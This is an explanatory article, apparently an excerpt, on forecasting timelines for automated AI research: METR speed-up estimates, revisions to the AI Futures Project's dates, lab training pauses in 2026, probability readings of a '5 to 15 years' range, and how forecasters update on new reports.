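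That assumption soon failed for the most important quantity here, how much AI speeds up AI research. In February the speed-up was behind the scenario, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead. Both comparisons rely on rough estimates, so the change may partly reflect better data.

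The group's own dates also moved, first later and then earlier. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, describes the group's December 2025 model, which forecast autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo noted that his group's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many others had also moved their dates later over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, and by November its date for a superhuman AI researcher was 2027.

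### Where the uncertainty comes from

Forecasters can remove some of the uncertainty, without new evidence, by specifying which event they are forecasting. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind, from AI with a particular ability, through AI research done without people, to the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. He expects these to follow each other quickly, but anyone who expects long gaps needs a separate date for each.

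Naam points out that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own. Extrapolations of the chart suggest that AI may start completing tasks alone within a year. But that step may require abilities that neither benchmarks nor supervised work has tested, in which case progress so far is a poor guide to how long it will take. More evidence could help show what benchmarks miss.

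Forecast dates depend on whether the cause of the recent speed-up is temporary or lasting. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers a case in which horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven. Horizons would then be about ten times as long as under the old rate, and would stay about two years ahead of the old trend. But if the speed-up is temporary, extrapolating the fast rate indefinitely would make forecasts too early. A target ten doublings away would take just under three years at the fast rate, nearly six at the old rate, and nearly five if the fast rate lasted one more year before returning to the old one.

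Whether feedback strengthens or fades depends partly on r, but also on how much faster AI progresses when researchers work faster. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that the uplift would have to be about ten times larger, or about 40-fold, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up all the researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. By its account, the AI Futures Project's model requires about eightfold. If uplift keeps growing at the rate Kokotajlo assumes for coding, it would take about 16 months to go from fivefold to 40-fold.

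The supply of chips and power matters most after the next few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before. This delays their 65% window by six months to a year, so it now runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep expanding at the present rate much beyond 2030, because that would cost trillions of dollars.

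### Pauses and a slower pace

AI developers deliberately slowed some of their training in 2026, which had previously been only a hypothetical possibility. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

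A pause delays the date when a company reaches autonomous self-improvement by at most the length of the pause. The August pause therefore delayed OpenAI by at most two weeks, and probably by less, because it didn't stop all research. The delay to the first arrival at any company can be even shorter. If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for six, the second company gets there first, three months later than the leader would have. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, so it could have caused a longer delay, but competitors that kept working would still limit the delay to the first arrival.

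Slower development would stretch all the remaining time. If every company worked at half speed from now on, a range of 5 to 15 years would become 10 to 30, whereas a three-month pause by all of them would add only three months to each end. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump among his opponents.

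The call doesn't yet justify much later dates. Anthropic's pledge includes outside evaluators working within the company, which makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't itself cause one. METR still put Anthropic's pace in October at about twice the old rate, but its method fits a trend to a year of models, so it would hardly register a change made a few weeks earlier.

Readers also have to adjust forecasts that assume no slowdown, such as those of the AI Futures Project, before comparing them with forecasts that allow for one. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give forecasts of 50% and 35% because only one of them assumes no slowdown.

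### "5 to 15 years" as probabilities

The range becomes easier to compare with other forecasts when it has a probability and a shape. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice, because it allows no dates in the past and has a long tail of late ones. If m is the median and s the spread, the chance that the event happens within t years is

P(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. The median of a range from 5 to 15 is √(5 × 15), or about 8.7 years. The spread s is 0.43 if the range holds the central 80% of the probability and 0.81 if it holds the central 50%. The table counts from mid-November 2026.

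| | Range holds 80% | Range holds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 0.05% | 4% |
| Within 3 years | 0.7% | 10% |
| Within 5 years | 10% | 25% |
| More than 15 years away | 10% | 25% |
| More than 30 years away | 0.2% | 6% |

The same wording can therefore mean that arrival within three years is almost impossible or that it has a one-in-ten chance, and a safety planner would treat these very differently. The chance also depends on the assumed shape of the probability distribution. If the event had the same chance of happening each year until it happened, a median of 8.7 years would imply a 21% chance within three years.

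Neither reading comes close to Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, or to the AI Futures Project's view that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Widening the range can't close the gap, because as long as the median is 8.7 years, the chance of arrival in the next two years stays below 50%. The two groups of forecasters must either disagree about the technology or mean different events.

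Clark's forecast gives fully automated research about 15 times the probability of arriving by the end of 2028 that the wider reading does. The wider reading gives 2.4 times the probability that Clark does to it not arriving by then. Its arrival by that date would therefore be much stronger evidence against the wider reading than its absence would be against Clark's forecast.

### Two clusters behind one range

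Combining forecasts into one range can hide that hardly anyone expects a date in the middle of it. Suppose half of a group expects the event in about two years and the other half in about 20, each with a lognormal spread of 0.4. The combined forecast has a median of 6.3 years but gives only a 12% chance of arrival in 5 to 15 years. It gives a 42% chance of arrival within three years, and most of the remaining probability lies beyond 15.

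A single forecaster can have such a divided view. According to *METR Time Horizons*, some people at AI companies have said their forecasts have two peaks, though the post describes this as a bit overstated. They reasoned that much AI progress comes from buying more chips, so either companies reach human-level AI during the current rapid expansion, or the expansion slows around 2030 and many years of small efficiency gains follow. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can divide a forecast similarly, because progress after full automation either speeds up or slows down.

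Someone whose forecast is split between early and late dates should revise it in jumps. In the example, if three years pass without the event, most of the early cluster's probability is gone and the median moves from 2033 to 2045. With a single peak, the median would shift later much more gradually. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasters might also become less confident if timelines turn out longer, because the remaining probability spreads over more years.

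### Updating on one new report

A forecaster who reads a striking report has to ask how much more likely its findings would be if the event were near than if it were not. Suppose she gives a superhuman AI researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if one will arrive by then as if one won't. Her odds rise from 15:85 to 45:85, or about 35%. That is a large change, but the probability is still well below 50%.

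She also has to avoid counting evidence she already had. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 before METR estimated 1.9. If she had already taken those figures into account in her 15%, METR's findings might be only 1.5 times as likely if the event is near as if it is not, and her probability would rise to 21%. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their dates earlier, but he also worries that some have now overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

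Forecasters should also update less when a report's own estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reviews the study's main limitations and still considers the central finding significant, which seems right. But an acceleration of 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, would hardly change a forecast, so forecasters should average over the possible values instead of updating as if 1.9 were certain.

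New evidence can lower the chance of automation by an early date while raising it for a later one, and a new median alone would not show this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. It also saw a reasonable case that the same year should raise the chance of automation by 2033, since the steady trend in time horizons had become more trustworthy, but it didn't think this outweighed the reasons for expecting later dates.

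It helps when forecasters decide in advance which evidence would change their forecast, and in which direction. Redwood Research's essay on Mythos does this in its title, which states that a real fourfold gain in productivity would radically shorten the author's timelines. The author doubted the gain.
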